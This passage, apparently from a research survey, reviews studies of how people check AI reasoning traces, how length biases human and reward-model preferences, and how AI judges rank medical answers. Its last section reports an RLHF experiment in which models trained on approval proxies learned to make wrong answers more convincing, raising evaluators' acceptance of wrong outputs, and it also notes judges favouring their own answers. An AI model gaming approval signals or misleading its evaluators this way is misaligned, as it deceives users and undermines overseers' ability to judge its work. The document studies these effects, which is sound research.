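Even people asked to examine a trace tend to read it selectively. In a small study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors found long traces repetitive and hard to follow. Some focused on the initial plan, while others looked for key assumptions or results. Experts interviewed for *ReTrace* (2025) preferred to read a summary first and open only the details they wanted. One participant in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) said it might not be practical to read the reasoning every time.

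Usage logs from a security tool suggest that people read more when they can choose a small part of an explanation. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), six of the 16 participants opened the optional long explanation, 12 times in total, while 12 of the 16 opened explanations of individual steps, 134 times in total. The tool explained software flaws and did not show a model's reasoning trace.

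Experiments may overstate how much of the reasoning people normally read, because they display it automatically, whereas ChatGPT typically hides it in a menu that users have to open. In the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues made the reasoning appear word by word so that people would read it, but 20 words per second is several times faster than most people read.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether having to open the explanation themselves changes how people respond to an AI's answers. Their 68 participants decided whether to accept answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the West Coast. People accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when it appeared after a delay and 88% when they had to click to see it. The differences were not significant. The reasoning was only a few sentences long, and in the example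 printed in the paper, the answer was correct even when the reasoning contained a mistake. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people accept wrong answers after skipping a long trace.

A trace could persuade people who don't read it, because its length or the time it takes to appear may suggest effort. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of a chatbot that displayed short "thinking" messages took the time it spent as a sign of effort, and some said they trusted its suggestions more as a result. To separate the effect of a trace's content from the impression of effort, researchers could show some people a readable trace and others only its length and the time the model took to write it.

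### What readers can learn from a trace

Reading a reasoning trace carefully may not be enough to understand how a model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a trace had influenced later ones, then compared their choices with measurements of how the model's text changed when a step was different. People were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who finds a mistake in a trace may therefore not know whether the answer depends on it.

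Expert readers seem to benefit from step-by-step reasoning. In the experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, such reasoning improved physicians' diagnoses more than a list of possible diagnoses did. The researchers attribute this mainly to physicians becoming better at judging whether the AI was right.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) also suggests that doctors consider the quality of a trace. Physicians compared OpenAI's o3 with other versions of its output and ranked the answers by how much they would rely on them. They ranked o3's answer first in 58% of the cases in which they preferred its reasoning, but in only one of the 50 cases in which they rejected its reasoning because it was circular or contained invented facts. Most participants in the exam experiment had far less knowledge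 they could use to check a trace.

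## Experiments that plant errors in step-by-step reasoning

Researchers can test whether people check an AI's reasoning by planting a mistake in one step of a sound chain and asking them whether anything is wrong. Because the researchers know where the mistake is, they can distinguish readers who found it from those who only suspected there was one. But participants know they are looking for mistakes, so they probably read more carefully than someone who just wants an answer.

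### Checking a few steps out of many

A simple model shows why the number of steps might matter. Suppose one of the n steps in an explanation is wrong, and a reader picks k steps at random to check and always recognises a fault in a step they check. Then

$$P(\text{fault found}) = \frac{k}{n}$$

If an explanation contains one wrong step and a reader checks four steps at random, they will find the error 80% of the time when there are five steps and 20% of the time when there are twenty. A reader who accepts every answer in which they find no error will therefore accept 20% of wrong answers with five-step explanations and 80% with twenty-step explanations.

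Longer chains usually contain more faults, but that hardly helps a reader who checks only four steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 23% of five-step chains and 64% of twenty-step chains contain a fault. Four checks find a fault in about 19% of chains of either length, so the reader catches 82% of the faulty five-step chains but only 29% of the faulty twenty-step chains.

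The model leaves out several things that real readers do. Someone who skims the whole text may notice that two figures contradict each other without checking either. Readers also choose where to look, and those who go straight to the decisive calculation do better than chance. But many readers would not recognise a fault when they saw it. If they recognised only half the faults they saw, both detection rates would halve.

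Errors can also spread. If a wrong number carries over into three later steps, four of the twenty steps contain it, and four random checks include at least one of them 62% of the time. This helps only if the reader compares each step with the original problem, because the three later steps will look correct to a reader who checks only that each line follows from the one before.

The model's biggest simplification is assuming that people check a fixed number of steps, since they might check more in longer chains. Most of the experiments below used chains of four to seven steps, which a willing reader can check in full, so they don't test the model on the long chains where it predicts the most harm.

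### One problem in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects how well people find errors. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. The solutions averaged about four steps. The researchers then put a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions.

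The six formats were an ordinary chain of thought, an answer that GPT-5 wrote without being asked to reason, a majority vote over five chains, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a general template that GPT-5 applied to the problem. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, judged the solutions and later chose the format that had helped them most.

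| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Planted errors flagged | Right step, when people named one | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 96% | 60% | 13% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 92% | 95% | 8% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 93% | 73% | 13% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 96% | 57% | 19% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 92% | 90% | 21% |
| Template | 14% | 96% | 52% | 17% |

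Lim and colleagues conclude that people preferred planned and decomposed formats but checked plain chains of thought better. Only the claim about checking has much support. The planned format got 13 preference votes, while the plain chain and the decomposed format got 11 each. On eight more specific questions, such as which format made errors easiest to detect, the plain chain got slightly more votes in total than any other format.

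People flagged over 90% of the planted errors in every format, but they located the errors more accurately in the plain chain. Among people who named a faulty step, 21 out of 22 named the right one in the plain chain, compared with 12 out of 21 in the plan format. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason for it is that a plan lists each operation before the solution carries it out, so the same mistake seems to be in two places.

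The false alarms are weaker evidence. People wrongly flagged two of 26 correct plain chains and five of 24 correct solutions with subproblems, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The mix of tasks also differed, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats.

The high detection rates probably overstate how well people check a single explanation. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Someone who had already read a correct solution could spot an error in a later one by comparing the two. Lim and colleagues also counted the response "I cannot determine" as flagging an error.

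### Errors in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided such comparisons by showing each of their 800 participants only one explanation. Participants saw an image and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one flaw planted by the researchers: a missing necessary step, a step that contradicted another, or a detail that was not in the image or the description.

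People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the sound chains. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what the argument needs. Some may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

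Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning that six AI models wrote for such situations. An AI checker had trouble with them too, finding 31% when the researchers asked it the same general question they had asked people. Once they gave it definitions of the three flaws, it found 79% and raised no more false alarms than before. Specific instructions might also help human readers, but the researchers did not test this.

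The AI's verdict matched the label in the scenario dataset in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest. The table shows how people responded when the verdict matched the label and when it didn't.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement with correct verdict (1–7) | Agreement with wrong verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
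| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

People who agreed with the verdict missed more errors. When the verdict was wrong, people reported more errors in every kind of chain in the table, including the sound ones. The gap between flawed and sound chains stayed about the same, at 27 points for missing steps when the verdict was correct and 21 when it was wrong. People who disagreed with a verdict seem to have been more willing to call its reasoning faulty, but no better at telling faulty reasoning from sound.

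Reporting an error could also have lowered participants' agreement, because they answered the question about errors first and may have wanted to be consistent. Park and colleagues write that their findings do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention.

The flaws had little effect on whether people accepted wrong verdicts. Average agreement with a wrong verdict was below 3 out of 7 even when the reasoning was sound, presumably because people had moral views of their own. Someone who can't solve a calculus problem has no such check on the answer. The flaws lowered agreement with correct verdicts more, so noticing a flaw sometimes led people to doubt a correct answer.

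Park and colleagues also varied the tone by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "definitely", which barely changed the length. People reported an error 50% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. These rates average 46%, compared with 58% for the three kinds of flawed chain, so they appear to include responses to sound chains. Part of the drop could therefore be because people raised fewer false alarms. But the researchers report that the drop was largest for chains with missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also led people to miss some real errors.

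### Interactive displays

If people miss errors because a block of text is hard to check, a better display might help. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presented the steps of solutions to school maths problems as ordinary text, highlighted blocks, lines of simple code or a graph whose arrows connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it. The last three formats also had colour-coded variables, a summary of the problem and, in most cases, buttons to move through the steps one at a time.

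The 125 participants were undergraduates, and each used one display to judge ten solutions of four to seven steps.

| Display | Judgements correct | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted blocks | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column, which Zhou and colleagues call an error detection rate, also includes judgements of correct solutions. Each person saw ten solutions, nine of them wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. A display that only made people more suspicious would therefore have raised the score.

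The published accuracy still puts limits on how many wrong solutions people accepted. If D is the share of wrong solutions they rejected and C the share of correct ones they accepted, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9D + 0.1C$$

Since C must be between 0 and 1, people who saw ordinary text accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions, and people who saw the graph accepted between 5% and 16%. The graph lowered acceptance of wrong solutions by at least two points, and by about 13 points if both groups treated the correct solutions alike. A real improvement seems more likely given the second column, because suspicion alone would not help anyone name the faulty step.

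Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test result for accuracy, identifying the faulty step and time, and at least two of these are probably copying errors. The three interactive displays did not differ significantly from each other, so it's unclear whether the graph itself helped or whether people benefited from the summary, the colours and the buttons.

Coloured highlights can also mislead readers. *HoT* (2025) tested chains of thought with highlights that link facts in the question to the places where the answer uses them. People who saw the highlights judged answers in nearly 25% less time, but they also tended to believe that the answers were accurate. This tendency would improve their judgements overall if most answers were correct, but it would also lead them to accept more of the wrong ones.

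Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. The errors arose naturally. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that listed its actions and summarized them. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium ended with a wrong result. On another task, the agent's log showed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

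The researchers then tested several ways to summarise the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of what the task required. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart shows that the agent took sensible steps, but not whether it carried them out correctly.

In the final study, 12 people used a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A study this small could have missed a useful gain in accuracy. The added confidence is a concern because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have less reason to recheck it.

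People who actively check an AI's work can still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, even though how often they found defects varied a lot.

### Finding faults in long traces

A reasoning model's trace can have a hundred steps or more. In the simple model, a reader who checks four of 97 steps at random has a 4% chance of finding a single faulty one, so the reader needs to know which steps to check.

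*When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine experienced users, who checked the model's reasoning in different ways. Besides looking at the plan or the main results, one watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Some searched the web or compared the reasoning with what they already knew. They had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction, and they wanted software that would point out likely errors.

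The researchers built a tool called ReasonDiag, which divides a reasoning trace into sentences and identifies which sentences depend on which others. It looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from them to the later steps they affect.

One user, a mathematics student, had to explain why the answer to a 97-step calculation was wrong. She followed the red lines back from the answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another user examined a trace about a baseball record. The model first gave a statistic from memory with the words "but I'm not sure" and later used it as an established fact, so someone who checked only the later steps would have seen no sign of doubt.

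The tool let these people trace a mistake to its origin without reading everything in order. It's not clear that it made their judgements more accurate. Sixteen users rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps, but the researchers did not compare them with people who read the plain text or measure how often the users were right.

ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors on average in 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a standard prompt caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms occurred because it misjudged one early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. Users would have to check the flags themselves, and those who trust the tool may stop looking for the errors it missed.

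### Steps and words

None of these experiments varied the number of steps while keeping the word count, tone and mistake the same, and perhaps no published experiment has. The table shows how the closest ones differ from that design.

| Study | Steps | Why it does not isolate the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | About four on average | Wording, length and detail changed with the format |
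| Park and colleagues | One fewer when a step was missing | Removing the step was itself the error |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four to seven with every display | The researchers kept the number similar on purpose |
| *When the Chain Breaks* | Dozens to over a hundred | No comparison with shorter traces |

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is an older study that comes closest to varying the steps themselves, though it did not use chains of AI reasoning. People used sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one task, they decided whether a recommendation fitted the rules. Some rules depended on intermediate concepts, such as a named combination of weather and mood, which people had to work out first.

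The researchers used one, three or five of these concepts. They either defined each one on a separate line or wrote the whole condition into the rules that used it. Switching between these two formats keeps the logic the same but changes the number of separate pieces and, somewhat, the number of words.

Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to the time people needed. Putting the concepts on their own lines also slowed people down, by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine, even though each line was simpler. Neither change significantly affected accuracy. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found large effects on time and little effect on accuracy, although accuracy tended to fall as explanations got longer.

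These participants spent more time when there was more to work through, contrary to the simple model's assumption that people check a fixed number of steps. But the researchers had told them to put accuracy first, and they could not answer reliably without using every concept. A chatbot user can stop reading at any point and accept the answer. The rules were also always right, so participants were looking for a recommendation that broke them, not for a flaw in the reasoning.

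A further difficulty is that an explanation can have more steps either because it contains more reasoning or because it divides the same reasoning into smaller pieces. For example, the cost of 12 boxes of eight pens at 50 cents per pen can appear as one calculation, 12 × 8 × 0.50 = 48, or as two, 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 × 0.50 = 48. The second version gives the reader an intermediate result to check and makes each check easier.

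Under the simple model, the effect of adding steps depends on their size. Suppose a reader has time to check four of five large steps, and so finds the fault 80% of the time. If the writer divides those steps into 20 small ones that each take a quarter as long to check, the reader can check 16 of them and still finds the fault 80% of the time. If the 20 steps are instead as large as the original five, the reader can check only four and finds the fault 20% of the time. Researchers who recorded only the number of steps would treat the two 20-step explanations as equal.

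## Length in human preference labels and reward models

In the experiments above, people judged answers that researchers had prepared. Developers who train chatbots rely more on preference labels for pairs of ordinary model outputs. In several well-known collections of these labels, people chose the longer output more often than the shorter one. But nobody assigned the lengths at random, so people may have chosen the longer outputs because they were better.

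### Separating length from quality

Length can correlate with ratings across a whole dataset even if raters don't favor longer answers, because some kinds of question get both longer answers and higher ratings. Researchers can rule out this explanation by comparing only answers that one model gave to the same prompt. Even then, longer answers may get higher ratings because they contain more useful information.

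Researchers can use matched pairs to vary length while holding the information roughly constant. They have a model expand a correct solution without changing the result, then measure how often an evaluator prefers each version to the same wrong solution. An evaluator that responds only to correctness will choose the two versions equally often. This method works best in mathematics, where a correct solution can be short or long.

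For votes that people have already cast, regression is more practical. A simple version estimates the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \text{logistic}\bigl(q_A - q_B + \beta\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\bigr)$$

where q is the overall strength of the model that wrote each output, ℓ is the output's length, and the logistic function converts any number into a probability. If β is positive, longer outputs win more often than the strength of the models would predict. In *Search Arena* (2025), researchers added feature differences in this way to a model of over 12,000 votes on AI search tools. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) covers about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed site and includes formatting and vocabulary as well as length, since a long answer may also have more headings and lists.

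Regression can't show whether raters liked the extra length or the extra information. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measured how scores changed with length when two models were asked for concise, default and detailed answers, then used the result to adjust the scores of ten models. The researchers caution that asking for more detail also changes the content, so the adjustment does not remove the influence of length.

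### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference data. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a collection of human judgements of long answers to open-ended questions. It won 59.6% of the time in a set of technical questions where upvotes decided the winner, and 63.1% in a set of artificial dialogues.

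The reward models trained on these labels depended on length far more than those percentages suggest. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. The reward model matched the human choice 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues tracked how reward models learned from each pair of answers. The models continued to have low confidence on most pairs. In most of the pairs where they became confident, the labels favored the longer answer. When they were confident but wrong, the labels had usually favored the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, so even a weak preference for longer answers in the labels can dominate what a reward model learns.

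Singhal and colleagues then trained chatbots with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT questions, the chatbot trained this way beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. The two rewards also performed about equally well on the other datasets.

AI annotators chose the winners and may have favoured length themselves, which limits this result as evidence that RLHF mainly makes answers longer, although people often cite it that way. Length also can't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers took the longest of eight responses from the original chatbot, these were longer than the length-trained chatbot's responses (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Training for length while penalising large departures from the original chatbot seems to have changed the answers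 in other ways too.

### Correcting benchmarks for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, dealt with the same problem in AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary responses from 50% to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

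To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted the regression

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Bigl(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\bigl(\tfrac{\Delta \ell}{\sigma}\bigr) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Bigr)$$

The first two terms represent the quality of the model and the baseline, Δℓ is the difference in length between their responses, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an already large difference in length has little effect. Setting Δℓ to zero gives the predicted win rate for responses of equal length.

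After this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). However, its voters may also favour long answers, so the higher correlation does not show that the corrected benchmark is better at rewarding correct answers.

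Since then, some benchmark designers have started to penalise length directly. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical AI system, describes the penalty in OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, which subtracts 0.0000294 points for every character beyond 2,000. The system's answers averaged 4,383 characters, and a response of that length would lose about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers cut the average to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. A fixed penalty like this favours shorter responses even when the extra text is useful.

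Huang and colleagues (2024) removed the effect of length from the scores of 33 reward models, which raised the models' average on a standard test by 3.11 points (cited in DatologyAI, 2026, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*). Developers have also started to curate training data so that longer responses are not automatically preferred.

### Reward models on short and long maths solutions

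In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs to test whether this curation worked. For each of a set of school maths problems, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words) from a small LLM. They then had the same LLM expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often five reward models scored each correct version above the wrong solution. The last column gives the result for the long version after a correction described below.

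| Reward model | Concise correct solution chosen | Verbose correct solution chosen | Change | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points | 69.8% |

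DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length. Its 83.7% therefore reflects a preference for long text rather than an ability to recognise correct maths. It would presumably also score a long wrong solution above a short correct one, but the test included no long wrong solutions.

The four newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove the preference for length have overcorrected, so that a concise wrong answer sometimes scores higher than a verbose correct one. Even with this penalty on length, all four models still chose the long correct solution more than half the time.

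Some of the penalty may be deserved, because the LLM that wrote the long versions had only eight billion parameters and may have added mistakes or confusing passages along with the extra words. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates verbose solutions from concise ones, and removed it. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models, which makes a real length bias more likely. But if the expanded solutions tended to contain more mistakes, the direction could partly represent those mistakes.

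The direction of the bias also depends on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B did worse on verbose maths solutions, but on a general benchmark it tended to give longer responses higher scores (a correlation of 0.27). That correlation mixes different prompts, so it could reflect which prompts get long responses rather than a preference for length.

Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt and found that the correlation between length and reward had an average absolute value of only 0.10 for general instructions and 0.08 for maths. Singhal and colleagues had earlier found correlations between 0.55 and 0.72 in their three datasets. Removing the remaining length bias raised the accuracy of the top-scoring maths answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

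A few words of doubt affected the reward models' rankings more than hundreds of extra words did. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models ranked those answers above wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Training a chatbot with such a reward model may therefore discourage the expressions of uncertainty that helped people judge answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

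### AI judges of medical answers

Developers now often have LLMs compare outputs because human raters are slow and expensive. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one.

Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, after controlling for which model wrote each one. This is about as large as the judges' bias toward their own answers, which they ranked 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In a second task, where the models talked with simulated patients, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.7 to 3.0 places higher.

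These judges may have been right to prefer the longer answers. An answer to a doctor's question may need to include doses, exceptions and warnings, and the judges scored completeness before they ranked the answers. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper came out, so nobody could compare the AI rankings with theirs. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that completeness can't explain, in which AI judges gave long medical responses high scores even when they were paired with unrelated questions.

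Judges that favour long answers may still judge them at least as accurately as short ones. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length and measured how accurately AI judges assessed each group. The relationship between length and accuracy differed between datasets, and in one, some judges were more accurate on longer outputs.

### Wrong answers tend to be longer

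If wrong answers were usually longer, raters who preferred longer answers would favour wrong ones even if they ignored content. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small open models on factual questions and found that hallucinated (fluent but false) answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen correct one about two thirds of the time (AUC 0.67 and 0.69 for the two models).

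The researchers suggest that a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. But they also counted refusals as hallucinations, which may explain part of the difference in length. A refusal usually takes at least a sentence, while the correct answer to a trivia question may be a single name. The pattern may differ for questions that need a long answer.

Editing gives more direct evidence that adding text can add errors. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested several LLMs on rewriting physicians' messages to patients to sound more empathetic. Edited versions of messages under 200 characters contained on average 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the originals, depending on the model. For most models, the share of accurate facts was 12 to 23 percentage points lower in edited short messages than in edited long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added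 facts to short messages, but its accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%, so adding text does not have to introduce errors.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for preference labels. Suppose the wrong answer is the longer one in 69% of pairs, and a rater who cannot judge the content picks the longer answer 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT. The rater then picks the wrong answer in

$$0.69 \times 0.557 + 0.31 \times 0.443 \approx 52\%$$

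of cases, barely more than half. A reward model that always gave the longer answer a higher score would pick the wrong one 69% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the AUC compares answers to different questions, while a rater compares two answers to the same one.

### Preferences compared with correct answers

Most preference data can't show how often raters prefer a longer wrong answer to a shorter correct one, because the data come largely from open-ended chat, where there is often no single correct answer and a longer reply may be more useful. Extra length can matter much less when a question has a definite answer. DatologyAI, which curates training data, reports that its model answered 69.1% of questions correctly on a set of image-based tests with about 30 tokens per response, while a similar-sized reasoning model scored 70.4% with 1,284.

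*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched raters' explanations of their choices for keywords. About 49% contained words related to correctness and 31% contained words related to length. These figures don't show how often raters chose an answer because it was longer, since the length keywords include both "concise" and "detailed". The correctness keywords include "complete" and "missing", which may also describe how much an answer covers.

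*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compared human choices with the known answers to 2,773 maths prompts, which GPT-5.2 had picked from a larger set as having definite answers. People chose the correct answer 74% of the time, and the style of the explanation also influenced their choices. The remaining 26% may include ties, so wrong answers may have won less often than that.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, counted ties separately. They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual responses to each prompt and inserted errors into one by hand. Three non-expert raters compared the responses and declared a tie 18% of the time. When they did choose, they picked the response without the planted errors 77% of the time, so they preferred the one with planted errors in about 19% of all comparisons.

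GPT-4o did worse than the raters when the researchers simply asked it to pick the better response, agreeing with the known answer 63% of the time. Letting it check facts on the web raised this to 81%. Without web access, a longer prompt that asked it to write its own response first raised it to 78%.

Longer text can also seem more accurate. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 participants rated a brief legal document and a verbose one that the researchers had written to be of comparable quality. Thirty-four people rated the verbose document higher for correctness, nine rated the brief one higher, and 32 rated them about the same. This result is unlikely to be chance, but the study used only one document of each kind, so a difference other than length could explain it.

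In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also rated answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. The answers they preferred were longer on average, and long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% against 24%). However, long answers may have come from harder cases, since failures were also more common when the case description was long.

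In the 5,164 comparisons with complete accuracy ratings, the clinicians preferred the answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time. They rated the two answers equally accurate 36.9% of the time and preferred the more accurate one in the other 61%. But the same person gave both the preference and the ratings, so a clinician misled by a long, confident answer would probably have rated it as accurate too. The 2.1% figure could therefore leave out many cases in which the preferred answer was less accurate.

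Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features best predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit (pseudo-R²) that is zero for features that predict nothing. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, the group they call surface features scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. They conclude that surface features matter slightly more than safety. But the surface group combines length with ratings of clarity and completeness, and completeness can matter clinically, as when an answer leaves out a drug interaction. The group's score also doesn't show how much length contributed.

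The clinicians' preferences may match their accuracy ratings less closely when answers are long. Across models, the correlation between how often clinicians preferred a model and its accuracy rating was 0.62 for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. With only about a dozen models, this difference could be due to chance.

To measure how length affects the choice of wrong answers, researchers would need to report results separately for pairs in which the wrong answer was longer and pairs in which it was shorter. As an invented example, suppose people choose the correct answer 74% of the time (odds of 2.85 to 1) when lengths are equal, and being longer multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.26, which corresponds to the 55.7% win rate in WebGPT. People would then choose the wrong answer 22% of the time when it was shorter and 31% of the time when it was longer. If the two kinds of pair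 were equally common, the overall rate would be about 26%, almost the same as if length had no effect.

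## Training experiments that reward human approval

If raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer because of how it is explained, training a chatbot on their choices could teach it to write more such answers. To test this, researchers have to train a model on human approval and then measure how often people misjudge its answers. In the best-known experiment, people accepted far more wrong answers after the training. Critics have since found serious faults in how the researchers trained the model.

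### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models on tasks that are hard to judge quickly. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

The rewards stood in for human approval. For the passages, the researchers used either a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena or one trained for this task. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The correlation between a proxy of this kind and human evaluators was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

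People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
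|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, people ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

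The table also suggests what happened to acceptance of correct outputs. Let A be the approval rate, E the share of mistaken judgements, c the share of outputs that are correct and H the acceptance rate for correct outputs. Accepted wrong outputs count towards both A and E, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other:

$$A - E = c\,(2H - 1)$$

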